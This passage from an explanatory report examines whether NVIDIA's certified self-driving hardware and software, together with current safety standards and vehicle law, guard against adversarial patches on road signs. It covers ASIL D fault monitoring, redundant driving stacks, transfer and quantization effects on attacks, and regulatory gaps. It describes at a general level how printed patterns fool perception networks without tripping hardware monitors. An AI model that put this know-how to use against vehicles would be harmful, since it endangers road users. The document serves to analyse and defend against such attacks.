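NVIDIA's *What Is A Robotaxi?* states that virtually every major developer of Level 4 cars uses NVIDIA technology. That group includes companies that only train or simulate on NVIDIA machines. Tesla, for example, trains its networks on them.

Fewer vehicles carry NVIDIA's computer. Zoox's robotaxis use NVIDIA DRIVE, as do the May Mobility vehicles that carry Lyft passengers in Atlanta. The Chinese robotaxi companies Pony.ai and WeRide have designed new models around NVIDIA's Thor computer. The Mercedes-Benz CLA is the first car for private buyers with NVIDIA's complete driving software, DRIVE AV. It is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. In January 2026, NVIDIA expected the system to reach American roads by the end of the year.

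Many of the largest projects are still plans. NVIDIA and Uber intend to launch robotaxis in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area in the first half of 2027 (NVIDIA, 2026). Bolt, a European ride-hailing company, wants at least 25,000 Level 4 cars from Lucid, built on Hyperion, and plans to start collecting data in Madrid in 2027. Mercedes-Benz, Volvo and Volkswagen's van division also have Hyperion projects. Potter reported in October 2026 that none of these European projects was yet a full commercial service (*Volvo, Mercedes And VW Turn To Nvidia For European Self-Driving Push*).

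### What ASIL D means

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, which concerns malfunctions. For each hazard, engineers consider how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. They use these factors to assign the hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), every technical requirement derived from the hazard inherits that level.

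The standard distinguishes random hardware failures, such as a part wearing out or a stray particle flipping a bit in memory, from systematic failures, which come from design mistakes such as bugs. According to *SISSA* (2024), the standard gives probabilities only for random failures, because systematic ones are hard to quantify. For systematic failures, it prescribes methods of design, review and testing, which are strictest at ASIL D. An "ASIL D" operating system is therefore one that a company developed under the strictest rules, but the label doesn't give the software's failure rate.

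Engineers measure random hardware failures in FIT (failures in time), where 1 FIT is one failure per billion hours. ASIL D requires that random hardware faults defeat a safety goal at a rate below 10 FIT, or less than once per 100 million hours. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics*, published by In Compliance Magazine, gives a target of 100 FIT for levels B and C, and none for A. If Bolt's 25,000 cars each drove 5,000 hours a year, they would drive 125 million hours in total, so random hardware faults in a function that just met the ASIL D target would defeat its safety goal about once a year across the fleet.

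All the hardware behind a safety goal shares those 10 FIT. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives the example of a control unit that uses 3 FIT, leaving 7 for the remaining parts.

Large chips can't reach such rates through reliable parts alone, so they rely on catching faults. If a circuit develops dangerous faults at a rate *λ* and its monitors catch a share *c* of them in time, the rate that remains is

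$$\lambda_{\text{remaining}} = \lambda\,(1 - c)$$

If faults occur at a rate of 500 FIT and monitors catch 99% of them, 5 FIT remain. The monitors can break too, and nobody may notice until they are needed. ASIL D therefore has a second target, which according to the chip maker Renesas is to catch more than 90% of combinations of faults.

### How the chip catches its own faults

Error-correcting memory stores extra check bits with the data. NVIDIA's *DRAM-ECC (Thor)*, written for the industrial version of the chip, describes 2 bytes of check data for every 32 bytes of content. The memory controller calculates the check data when it writes and checks the content against them when it reads. If one bit has flipped, the hardware corrects it and the system keeps running. If two have flipped, the hardware can detect the error but not correct it, so the chip resets and stops using that part of the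 memory.

Duplicated processors catch calculation errors. Two processors run the same instructions in lockstep, and a circuit compares their results. If the results differ, at least one processor is faulty. NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* describes four such pairs on Orin, in a separate area with its own clock and power supply. Unlike the rest of the chip, this "safety island" meets ASIL D for random faults. It also collects error signals from across the chip and can alert an external microcontroller. Thor has a safety island too, and other monitors check the chip's temperature, voltage and clock.

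The safety island is far too slow to run a large vision network. It executes about 10 billion instructions per second, while Orin can perform up to 254 trillion neural-network operations per second, about 25,000 times as many. Instructions and operations aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for that to change the conclusion. The best-protected processors can check a plan or control the brakes, while the networks that interpret the images run elsewhere on the chip.

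### Which certificates cover what

NVIDIA's safety report lists most of the assessments below. The last row comes from *NVIDIA Halos Safety Evaluation Framework*, by Topan, Anand and colleagues. TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland are independent German testing companies.

| What the assessor examined | Assessor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's core development process | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| Cybersecurity engineering process | TÜV SÜD | ISO/SAE 21434 |
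| Orin chip | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D for systematic failures, ASIL B for random faults |
| Orin board, and the chip and board together | TÜV SÜD | ASIL D, at the concept stage |
| DriveOS 6.0 | TÜV SÜD | ISO 26262, ASIL D |
| DRIVE AV driving software | TÜV Rheinland | Assessed against UN safety requirements for complex electronics |
| Level 4 system on Hyperion 10 | TÜV Rheinland | Safety planning and test strategy assessed |

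The list covers the older generation better, including Orin but not Thor. NVIDIA's migration guide pairs DriveOS 6.0 with Orin and DriveOS 7.0 with Thor. The company describes Halos Core as ASIL D compliant, but a certificate for one version of an operating system doesn't automatically cover the next. For the Level 4 system, TÜV Rheinland assessed NVIDIA's plans for managing and testing safety, a step that comes before assessing how well the finished system drives.

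A carmaker can still build an ASIL D function on Orin despite its ASIL B result, because ISO 26262 allows engineers to split a requirement between two sufficiently independent parts, each of which meets a lower level.

None of these results measures how often a network recognises a sign. According to TechDefused, a technology news site, NVIDIA described every line of code, chip and system in the Mercedes CLA as safety certified. Even if that description is entirely accurate, the car could still misread a sign.

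### The right calculation and the wrong answer

Suppose stickers on a stop sign cause a car's network to classify it as a speed limit sign. The hardware's fault monitors don't detect the error, because the hardware is working correctly. The camera accurately records the light from the altered sign. The memory controller calculates check bits for the pixel values, and they match when the chip reads the values back. The graphics processor performs the network's multiplications and additions correctly, so a second processor repeating them in lockstep would get the same wrong result. Temperature, voltage and clock are all normal.

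The same argument can be put in the notation of the first section. Let *f*(*x*) be the answer that the network's parameters *θ* give for an image *x*, let *g*(*x*) be what the chip actually outputs, and let *y* be the correct label. The car gets a wrong label only if the chip departs from the network or the network departs from the truth, so

$$P\big(g(x) \neq y\big) \;\le\; P\big(g(x) \neq f(x)\big) + P\big(f(x) \neq y\big)$$

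Fault monitors reduce the first term on the right but not the second. *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator* (2024) estimated that, for a small neural-network processor to match ASIL D, the first term would have to be as low as about one or two undetected errors in 10 quadrillion runs of the network. In the moving test by Eykholt and colleagues, the second term was at least 84.8% for the first network, and a perfect chip would not have lowered it.

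The hardware part of the ISO standard "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic systems. NVIDIA also warns in its safety report that a system can be hazardous while it functions as designed, for example by failing to detect a pedestrian. Topan and colleagues at NVIDIA call the traditional methods of functional safety "necessary but no longer sufficient".

A second Thor chip provides redundancy in case one breaks, but if both run the same network on the same images, both will misread the sign.

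Some attacks may still trigger a monitor. Electromagnetic interference that removes rows from an image could cause a checksum error on the camera's data link, and an attack that slows processing could make a task miss its deadline. Both are inferences from how such monitors work. The monitors wouldn't detect a printed pattern, because it reaches the computer as part of a valid image.

### Do NVIDIA's independent checks catch the error?

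NVIDIA supplements fault monitors with a second driving stack. A diagram it published in 2025 shows a single end-to-end driving model beside a modular stack with separate perception, prediction and planning. Safety guardrails and signs of anomaly or uncertainty determine whether the car follows the model's plan or a fallback plan. DRIVE AV has the same basic design, with an AI model for the main driving task and what NVIDIA calls a parallel "classical safety stack". At the launch of Alpamayo, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also listed a "policy and safety evaluator", according to Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026). TechDefused reports that this evaluator selects which stack is active at any moment.

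A second, different stack helps much more against adversarial inputs than a duplicated chip does, because the two stacks can get different results from the same scene. How much the second stack helps depends on what the attack does.

If the main model misses a pedestrian, the guardrail, like any outside check, can reject the plan only when its own sensors detect the pedestrian. That is more likely with radar or lidar than with the same cameras the main model uses. Software described as "classical" can also include neural networks. NVIDIA's safety report describes software that runs more than 20 of them at once, alongside conventional algorithms.

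The safety report mentions in passing that the software looks for traffic lights, stop signs, intersections and stop lines. This may be the most useful feature when an attacker hides a stop sign from the software, because stickers on the sign leave the painted line and the junction visible, and the car could still have a reason to stop. The protection is weaker where the road has no stop line, and all of these cues may come from the same cameras, but an attacker would still have to defeat several detectors.

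False objects are harder for this design to handle. A guardrail that checks for dangerous plans will probably accept an unnecessary stop, since braking usually seems cautious. Rejecting the stop would require the second stack's output to have high enough confidence to override an obstacle warning.

The evaluator also has to recognise that something is wrong before it can switch stacks. Many of the earlier experiments found that an attacked network can be confidently wrong, so low uncertainty isn't good evidence that a plan is safe. NVIDIA's descriptions support the claim that the architecture has a place for an independent check, but they don't include the rate at which the evaluator catches plans based on adversarial images. The check still has to be tested against particular attacks.

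Academic work on such monitors has a similar gap. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes a monitor that predicts the result of a driving command and rejects the command if it would be unsafe or make the trip impossible to complete. A simpler controller then takes over. The benchmark injects faulty commands directly, which is a sensible way to test the monitor's logic but doesn't cover attacks that also corrupt the monitor's data about the road.

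### What the platform can add to a defence

More computing power makes some of the slower defences practical. The certified defence for cropped signs runs a classifier up to 666 times per sign and frame. If each run took 1 billion operations, a car processing 30 frames a second would need 20 trillion operations per second for one sign, or 2% of Thor's top speed. Protecting a whole image takes much more computation. *ObjectSeeker* runs a detector 120 times per image. If each run took 100 billion operations, one camera would need 360 trillion operations per second at the same frame rate. Fourteen cameras would need about 5,000 trillion, while two Thor chips provide 2,000 trillion at best. The operation counts per run are illustrative, and real programs rarely reach a chip's top speed.

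The driving model also needs much of this capacity. In October 2026, NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Edge, a model with 2 billion parameters designed to run ten times a second on Thor (凤凰网, *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作*, 2026, in Chinese). It is a fifth the size of the first Alpamayo model. A carmaker could use the capacity this saves for a second perception path or a larger driving model.

The platform's data recorder could help investigators tell altered signs from dirty ones if it saves the camera image as well as the speed limit the car read. The manufacturer can then send a correction to every car over the air, once it has revalidated the network. These are inferences from what the functions do, and NVIDIA's documents don't present these functions as defences against adversarial inputs.

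Simulation is the largest part of what NVIDIA offers for validation. Its tools can rebuild a recorded drive as a three-dimensional scene, change the car's speed or add another vehicle, and run the driving software in a closed loop. Engineers can check the simulator by replaying a drive unchanged and comparing the result with what happened on the road. Halos SAFE, which NVIDIA announced in October 2026, links simulation with tests on the actual hardware, road trials and monitoring of cars in use. A developer could use the simulation tools to put adversarial patches on thousands of simulated signs.

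Topan and colleagues' guide to collecting safety evidence shows why somebody would have to do this deliberately. One of their example targets for a Level 4 car is no more than one camera error relevant to lane changes in 10,000 hours. If errors occur at random with an average of *M* hours between them, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is

$$P(\text{no errors}) = e^{-T/M}$$

This falls to 5% when *T* is about 3*M*, so a company needs roughly 30,000 hours of driving without such an error to support the target at 95% confidence. Topan and colleagues add that the hours have to reflect how customers drive. But customers hardly ever encounter an adversarial patch, so a fleet could meet the target with data that contain no attacks, and the result would provide no evidence about them. The guide recommends adding foreseeable events that are too rare to appear in the data, which could include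 altered signs, but it doesn't mention adversarial inputs.

The target is also 10,000 times less strict than the ASIL D limit for hardware, which is one failure in 100 million hours. The two aren't equivalent, since many camera errors cause no harm, but the comparison suggests that perception errors will limit a car's safety much more than random chip faults will.

### Shared software and shared weaknesses

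A common platform could let one attack work on cars from several makers, but how likely this is depends on what the cars share. Printed patterns exploit trained networks, so two cars with the same chip and unrelated networks have no special weakness in common. Many of the companies that use Hyperion or Thor, including Wayve, Pony.ai and Momenta, write their own driving software.

The risk is greater where makers also share NVIDIA's software. Bolt and Volvo have both chosen the Alpamayo Stack, and Bolt plans to put it into vehicles from several manufacturers. If the companies made few changes to the networks, a pattern that fooled one car might well fool the others. An attack that got past a shared safety check in one car might well get past it in the others too. Cars with the same cameras could also share a weakness, for example to flashing light. These are inferences, because none of the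 studies discussed so far tested one attack on several makers' cars with the same platform. Sharing a platform also means that a correction developed for one maker can help the rest.

The network in the car will probably differ from the one that attackers can download. The Week's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang launches Alpamayo, new AI platform for self‑driving cars* (2026) reports that NVIDIA intends Alpamayo as a "teacher" running in the cloud, with smaller versions in the car. Developers train the smaller network to imitate the larger one. A pattern designed on the public model would then be a transfer attack on the smaller network, and it is uncertain how often it would succeed.

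### Fewer bits per number

A network can also change when developers prepare it for the car. They usually train it with 16 or 32 bits per number, then convert it to a shorter format that takes less memory and runs faster on the chip. By NVIDIA's figures, Thor can perform 500 trillion operations per second on 16-bit floating-point numbers, 1,000 trillion on 8-bit ones and, according to the company's page for developers, more than 2,000 trillion on 4-bit ones.

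An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. If these are spread evenly between −1 and 1, a parameter of 0.300 becomes 0.302 with 8 bits and 0.333 with 4. Real formats introduce smaller errors because they space the values unevenly or use separate scales for small groups of parameters. The converted network is still a slightly different function from the original, and a certified chip faithfully computes the converted version.

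The effect of the conversion on attacks is uncertain, and what follows is inference. Rounding errors have more or less random signs, so they should mostly cancel, like the noise in the linear example. The changes in an adversarial image are aligned, so they add up. A pattern strong enough to survive printing, distance and changing light will therefore probably survive the conversion too. Near the boundary between two labels, however, the converted network may give a different answer from the original, so an attack may work on one and fail on the other. Rounding can also interfere with the gradients that an attack needs, which makes the network look more robust in a test than it is.

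Engineers should therefore test attacks against the converted network on the chip that will run it. This matters most for certified defences, because their proofs apply only to the network that was checked. If Saxena and colleagues' sign classifier were converted to 4 bits, engineers would have to repeat all 666 checks per image, and the certified share could be higher or lower than 60.0%.

### Who remains responsible

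A chip maker usually doesn't know which car its chip will go into. ISO 26262 therefore allows it to develop the chip as a "safety element out of context", based on stated assumptions about how others will use it. TÜV SÜD assessed Orin as such an element, according to *DRIVE Orin achieves safety certification for ISO26262*. The carmaker, or the supplier that builds the control unit, must then make sure the assumptions hold in the real vehicle.

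Texas Instruments says that its random-fault figures for one of its car chips apply only if the customer uses the recommended diagnostics and meets the assumptions of use. For example, a chip maker might assume that a separate microcontroller will respond to the chip's error signal. If the carmaker leaves out that connection, the chip may detect a fault without the car responding. The chip's certificate would still be valid, but it would no longer support the claim that the car is safe.

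Outsiders can't easily check these assumptions, because much of the documentation is confidential. In *Programming on Safety Island*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, johannes.gehring asked for the safety island guide, which he couldn't access. He hoped to run a video function on the island because it was already certified to ASIL D. But even when software runs on an ASIL D processor, its developers have to show that they met the ASIL D requirements for software.

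In principle, the chip maker is responsible for the arithmetic and the fault monitors when inputs are adversarial, whoever trained the network has to provide evidence about what it recognises, and the carmaker has to show that the whole vehicle is safe with both. In practice, these roles can overlap. NVIDIA supplies the chip, the operating system and the driving software for the Mercedes CLA, and Huang has said that it will also operate and maintain the software. NVIDIA is therefore also responsible for perception in that car, which it could reasonably have left to others if it had sold only the chip. Mercedes still has to satisfy itself that the complete car is safe.

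NVIDIA's competitors divide the work in different ways. Mobileye has traditionally sold its chips together with its own perception software, so it is responsible for both the calculation and the reading of the sign. Qualcomm, like NVIDIA, sells chips that carmakers can combine with its own driving software or someone else's. Tesla designs the in-car computer, trains the networks and builds the car, so it has no outside supplier of driving software to hold responsible.

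## What do safety standards and vehicle law require?

None of the standards or vehicle rules discussed here sets a minimum level of resistance to altered signs. Most require the manufacturer to look for risks, reduce them and document the result. A patch that hides a stop sign can come under these general duties, but the safety and cybersecurity standards each give engineers a reason to leave it to the other.

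In this section's test case, someone has stuck a printed patch on a stop sign on a public road. People can still read the sign, but the car's detector misses it. Nobody has altered the car or its software, and every component works as designed, so the case falls outside ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions.

### Four voluntary standards

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It deals with hazards caused by "functional insufficiencies", where engineers specified a function badly or it doesn't perform well enough. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that lead the system to behave dangerously, such as mud that makes the detector miss a stop sign. They also sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, then try to shrink both the known and the unknown hazardous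 groups. A developer can hardly count a type of adversarial patch as unknown once researchers have published it.

ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), covers insufficient performance, which seems to include a detector missing a sign that people can read. Graffiti that happens to confuse the detector is therefore a SOTIF problem. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, but only by people using the car, which rules out a vandal at the roadside. Its scope clause excludes "cybersecurity threats", so if someone applies the same paint to fool cars, its status depends on whether the engineers regard it as a cybersecurity threat.

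ISO/SAE 21434, the 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity, covers "electrical and electronic (E/E) systems in road vehicles, including their components and interfaces". Engineers first list the assets to protect and the properties that matter for each, such as integrity. They then work out how an attacker could compromise those properties, how feasible the attack is and how much harm it would cause. Finally, they decide what to do about the risk.

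Whether this process covers the patch depends on what the engineers list as an asset. If they list the camera's data, the patch hasn't compromised its integrity, because the camera has accurately recorded an altered scene. If they list the detector's output, the attack belongs in the analysis, because the patch has made that output false. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took the broader view in a report on AI in self-driving cars, which discussed adversarial examples and physical attacks as cybersecurity problems.

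The feasibility rating can also be wrong. One scheme in ISO/SAE 21434 bases the rating on the attacker's route, with network attacks rated highest and attacks that need physical access rated lowest. This suits attacks that require opening the car to reach its wiring, but anyone can reach a road sign. An engineer who classifies the patch as "physical" could therefore give it a low overall risk even if the possible harm is severe. Another scheme considers the time, expertise, equipment and inside knowledge an attacker needs, so it would distinguish a white-box attack from a transfer attack.

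ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles and builds on ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It addresses dangerous behaviour caused by "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in AI components. A missed stop sign is an insufficient output even when an attack causes it, so of the three documents, ISO/PAS 8800 gives engineers the most direct reason to treat a detector's vulnerability to attack as a safety problem. Developers still choose their own robustness targets.

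UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. The developer must write a safety case, which an independent assessor checks. The standard lists many hazards and common mistakes that the developer must consider, but it sets no minimum level of driving performance. It requires a security plan and leaves most of the detail to other standards. Because the safety case covers the whole vehicle, a developer probably couldn't leave out the patch just by making it another department's responsibility.

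A manufacturer could follow ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 carefully and still leave an adversarial patch out of both analyses. The safety team could exclude it because it is an attack, and the security team because it doesn't attack the electronics. The simplest remedy is to make one team responsible for alterations to a vehicle's surroundings, whichever standard that team normally uses.

### UN Regulation 155 and its list of threats

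In many countries, cybersecurity is also a legal condition for selling a car. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the current text of a rule from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), whose vehicle forum includes regulators from around the world. It applies to cars with at least one electronic control unit, including Level 2 cars, which the newer rules on automated driving don't cover.

Approval has two stages. An authority first checks the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, the set of processes by which the company finds, treats and monitors risks from development until the last car of the type is off the road. The certificate lasts at most three years. The authority then assesses each vehicle type, for which the manufacturer must carry out an "exhaustive" risk assessment and add and test proportionate protections. Afterwards, the manufacturer must watch for new attacks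 and report at least once a year. It must also manage risks from suppliers, which would include a company that provides the perception software.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Altered road signs aren't on the list, although several entries come close.

| Entry | Example in the annex | Countermeasure in the annex | Does it fit the patched sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 and 4.2 | Fake messages, including satellite positioning signals and messages from invented vehicles | Check that messages are authentic; protect cryptographic keys | No, because a road sign has no digital signature to check |
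| 16.3 | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Possibly, but the heading is about connectivity and the countermeasure wouldn't help |
| 20.4 | Falsified driving data, such as mileage or speed | Access control; comparing data from different sources | No, though comparing the camera with a map might help |
| 32.1 | Manipulating what a sensor measures, for example with a magnet near a gearbox sensor | Prevent and detect unauthorised access | Closest in wording, but the attacker needs no access to the car |

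The regulation lists fake positioning signals as a threat, so it isn't limited to attackers who break into the car. It also lists false vehicles sent to the car as radio messages, but not those shown to the camera as pictures. This may be because its definition of cybersecurity refers to vehicles "protected from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components".

The list's drafters did not aim to cover every risk or to specify technical solutions, according to a 2019 meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks international vehicle rules. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk", and if the listed countermeasures don't work for a risk, they must find one that does. Attacks on stop signs have been published for a decade, so it would be hard to argue that adversarial patches are not a relevant risk.

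But an unlisted threat is easier to overlook in practice. If a manufacturer ignores a threat in the annex, the authority must refuse approval. To refuse approval over a patched sign, which the annex does not list, the authority would have to argue that the risk assessment was not exhaustive or that the protections were inadequate. The authority also tests only a sample of the protections, focusing on risks that the assessment rated high. If the manufacturer rates the patch as unlikely, perhaps because of the feasibility scheme described above, the authority may never test the protections against it.

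Approval authorities must share with each other, through a common database, the minimum performance levels they use for each requirement. An authority could therefore adopt a minimum for altered signs without a change to the regulation, and others could comment on it or copy it.

### The UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum adopted its first worldwide rules for systems that perform the whole driving task, from Level 3 upwards. There are two versions because countries take part under two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that a UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, which then recognise each other's approvals. A global technical regulation (GTR) is a template that each country must turn into its own law. The United States, China and Canada take part in the treaty behind the GTR.

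The binding version, Regulation 185, is not yet in force. The United Nations notified countries of the draft on 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026). The regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so it could take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* gave the period as roughly one month, which doesn't match the notification.

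Both versions require an audited safety management system, which covers the ADS from development until after it goes on sale. The manufacturer also has to submit a safety case and test the ADS in simulation, on a track and on real roads. It must show that its simulations are realistic enough to count as evidence. Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer has to monitor them and report dangerous events, and the cars must record safety-related data.

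The draft GTR's driving requirements are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, quotes the requirement that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". The ADS must also detect and respond to relevant objects and obey traffic rules. Sidley notes that the GTR sets no quantitative performance requirements.

A car that drives past a stop sign altered with an adversarial patch has broken these requirements, whether or not someone caused the error deliberately. The ADS must also meet the general benchmark of being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, who would stop at a sign that people can still read. The benchmark is therefore strictest for attacks that people hardly notice, since even a careful human might miss the junction if someone had removed the sign altogether.

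It is less clear how a manufacturer would have to demonstrate this before the car goes on sale. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposal under which manufacturers would explain how they apply the human benchmark, and no method would be presumed better than another. Inside Global Tech adds that authorities will check whether the manufacturer's test scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. One authority could insist that patched signs are foreseeable and ask for a track test, while another might accept a safety case that leaves them out.

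Britain has pointed out a related weakness in the drafting of Regulation 185. In a paper that GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, it lists requirements with no matching assessment provision and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

The public summaries of the two regulations and their guidance don't mention attacks on perception, though a summary could easily omit such a detail. The nearest passage is a proposed guideline on which security problems manufacturers should report. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would replace the wording about a compromised control unit with "Any cybersecurity threat identified to safety relevant ECU" (electronic control unit). The new wording is broader because a manufacturer would have to report a threat before anyone had broken in. But it still concerns the control unit, and a manufacturer could argue that a sticker on a sign doesn't threaten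 one. The UN forum was due to consider the guidance in November 2026 and could adopt it in March 2027.

### What monitoring would notice

Monitoring vehicles after sale could reveal attacks that nobody tested for, but only if the manufacturer measures the right things. In October 2026, the European Commission presented research on safety indicators to the UN group that maintains the rules. The research compared 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes with normal driving. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with an area under the curve of 0.883 (the maximum is 1), and the time left before a collision did so with 0.832.

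Neither indicator would register a car that runs a patched stop sign at an empty junction, since there is no vehicle ahead and no collision is about to happen. The car's log would show no violation either, because the software never detected a sign. To find such a miss, the manufacturer would have to compare the car's behaviour with a source independent of the camera, such as a map or the record of other cars at the same junction.

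### A Dutch proposal for managing AI

On 26–27 October 2026, the Netherlands presented a proposal for an AI management system to the UN experts who discuss AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, it would be added to the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. Manufacturers would need processes for their training data, for developing and testing models, for controlling changes and for monitoring models in use. The proposal would avoid separate test procedures for AI products, and authorities would not have to approve a vehicle again after each model update.

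The Dutch proposal, which has not been agreed, could close the gap between the safety and security teams, because one system would cover the trained network whatever caused its errors. It would also help a manufacturer retrain the network quickly after discovering a dangerous adversarial patch. However, a manufacturer could also release an update that makes the network easier to fool, possibly without any authority checking it first. Much would depend on how well the company's own process tests each update.

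Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that when models plan directly from camera images, it is hard to see how they reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour or to find the cause of an accident. It proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such models need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules. The group planned to start its second phase of work on 7 December 2026 and has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments.

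Another British paper discusses whether suppliers could get approval for an ADS as a separate unit, as they already do for tyres and lights. A company such as NVIDIA could then have its driving software assessed once instead of separately for each carmaker. According to the paper, dividing the requirements might be difficult, companies might withhold information from each other, and legal responsibility could become unclear. The patched sign illustrates the first problem, because whether a detector misses the sign depends partly on which camera the carmaker chooses and where the camera is mounted.

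### The United States

The United States has no federal safety standard for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and seek recalls afterwards. Vulnerability to adversarial patches on road signs could in principle count as a defect if NHTSA judged the risk unreasonable, though none of the sources discussed here reports such a case.

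The US delegation voted for the GTR, but the vote doesn't change American law. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the treaty is expected to start a process for adopting all or part of a GTR. A country that decides it can't must give its reasons in writing. Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the UN text into its regulations.

NHTSA is instead working on its own performance requirements. Its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) announced that the process began in March 2026 and should lead to one or more federal standards. By law, these must be practicable and stated in objective terms, with objective test procedures, so a safety case alone wouldn't qualify. Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that an early step, an advance notice on how to assess the performance of an ADS, was on the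 government's agenda in July. Holland & Knight (2026) describes a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium linked to SAE International to support a national standard.

The agency is also replacing its 2017 voluntary guidance one chapter at a time. Possible chapters cover safety cases and testing methods. The comment period runs until at least July 2027. Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* notes that Congress has not yet decided what safety standards it expects or how far federal law should override state law.

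For now, NHTSA's main source of information about cars in use is the crash reports it orders companies to submit. Between June 2025, when a revised order took effect, and the end of that year, companies reported 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. By July 2026, NHTSA's discussions with companies had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls. The reports can reveal an attack, such as an altered road sign, only after a crash and only if someone connects the two.

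### The European Union and China

The EU approves vehicles before they go on sale. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) set the EU's own rules for fully automated vehicles, and it requires a safety management system, scenario-based testing and reports from cars in use. The Commission amended these rules in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026). Inside Global Tech expected the EU to incorporate Regulation 185 soon after its adoption. Level 2 cars come under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which leaves the driver responsible.

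The EU's AI Act addresses adversarial inputs more explicitly than any of these vehicle rules. Article 15, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures against "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". A patch on a stop sign fits that description, which doesn't require the attacker to break into the system.

Carmakers, however, don't have to satisfy Article 15 itself. The Act treats vehicles as products already covered by older approval laws, so most of its requirements don't apply to them directly. Instead, the Commission has to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes detailed rules for AI safety components in vehicles. It could turn Article 15 into a specific requirement for automated vehicles, such as a test with altered signs, but the Act doesn't set a required level of robustness.

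China also voted for the GTR. At a UN meeting in January 2026, its representative described a national regulation based on the draft GTR, with additional and more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). China's mandatory vehicle cybersecurity standard, GB 44495-2024, has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026. Its technical requirements cover external connections, communications, software updates and data. Like the annex to Regulation 155, these categories fit attacks that send something to the car's electronics better than attacks that alter a road sign.

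### Good processes or a pass mark?

Rules based on management systems suit a technology that changes with every software update. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation that is otherwise critical of the UN approach, agrees that manufacturers need continuing processes to keep their safety claims valid as the software changes. AAMVA (2026), which represents North American vehicle administrators, also prefers performance-based requirements to prescriptive ones. Attacks change quickly too. If the UN had based a test on the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues in 2018, a car could have passed it and still failed against a patch designed a year later.

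A fixed test could also mislead, because a manufacturer could train its network to pass a test that uses a few published patches, and the result would reveal little about how well the network resists new ones. Wang, He and colleagues' retrained detector had the same limitation. It resisted an older, unvarying poster much better than their own changing design.

Without a pass mark, two authorities can reach different conclusions from the same evidence, and a manufacturer can choose a target it already meets. Consumer Reports argues that the human benchmark is not enough unless regulators say how to measure it. It also warns that without independent review, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough. This worry applies most to the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Under Regulation 185,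 an approval authority reviews the safety case, but it still needs the expertise to notice when a type of attack is missing from it.

The public seems to want a test as well. In a December 2024 Consumer Reports survey of 2,130 American adults, 59% strongly supported and 20% somewhat supported a "vision test" to check that self-driving cars detect vehicles, people and objects as well as a human driver does. As described, the test would measure ordinary perception, so a car could pass it and still be vulnerable to adversarial patches.

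The critics have the stronger case on altered signs, because the weakness is known and an authority can test for it at modest cost. An authority could add a minimum test and keep the management system. It could also keep its patches secret and change them regularly, which would make it harder for manufacturers to train for the test. This might be more difficult under American law, since a federal standard needs an objective procedure that manufacturers can use to check their own cars. NHTSA could perhaps publish the method for generating patches without specifying the patterns, but it would then have to show that different patterns are equally hard to resist.

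## What would a sufficient safety argument contain?

A sufficient argument would show how the car behaves when an attacker has chosen the sign, pattern and place that cause it the most trouble. Ordinary driving hardly tests this, however far the cars travel. Developers usually present such an argument as a safety case, a structured set of claims and evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

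### Why mileage can't settle the matter

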